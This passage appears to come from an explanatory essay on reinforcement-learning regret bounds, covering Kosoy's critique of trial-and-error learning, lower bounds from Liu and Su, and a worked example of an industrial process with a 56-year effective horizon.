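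Kosoy has also complained that the known bounds require an agent to live through many multiples of the reset or mixing time, which amounts to learning by trial and error. By this standard, even the best rates for communicating environments are poor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an average regret of ε takes DSA/ε² steps, which is SA/ε² times the diameter D. With ten states and ten actions, reaching an average regret of 0.01 takes a million times the diameter.

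Better algorithms can improve this only up to a point. In the earlier example, the lower bound was 4,500 steps, or 225 times the diameter. Liu and Su also prove that during the first SA steps, every algorithm has an expected γ-regret of at least 1/20 per step in some environment, because it cannot yet have tried every action in every state.

The requirements are even higher if an agent with a fixed γ has to act well from whatever state it reaches. Liu and Su cite bounds on the number of steps at which an agent's future loss exceeds the best attainable by more than a given amount. For a normalised shortfall of e, the lower bound is about SA/e² effective horizons, or a million horizons with ten states, ten actions and e = 0.01. This bound allows for environments where moving between states takes about as long as the horizon, so an agent can spend a whole horizon recovering from one mistake.

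For the hourly industrial process, which has an effective horizon of 491,000 hours (56 years), the regret bound depends on how quickly the plant can recover from a bad decision. Suppose the plant has ten states and ten actions, and the agent achieves the optimal rate with a constant of one. The bound is then 0.064 if the diameter is 20 hours and 0.38 if it is a month. If the diameter is about 205 days, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

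Since the lower bounds apply to every algorithm, an agent can learn much faster only if it starts with a smaller class of environments or has another source of information, such as an advisor. In the same comments, Kosoy suggested restricting the class by assuming that the laws of the environment are analytic functions. The exact values of such a function on a small region determine it everywhere, so an agent could in principle predict the results of actions it has never tried. A program with an "if" clause, such as the password lock, does not allow this, because its behaviour on the inputs tested so far does not show what happens when the condition is met. Kosoy offered the idea as a line of research, without a regret bound, and noted that finding the best policy in continuous environments is infeasible in general.
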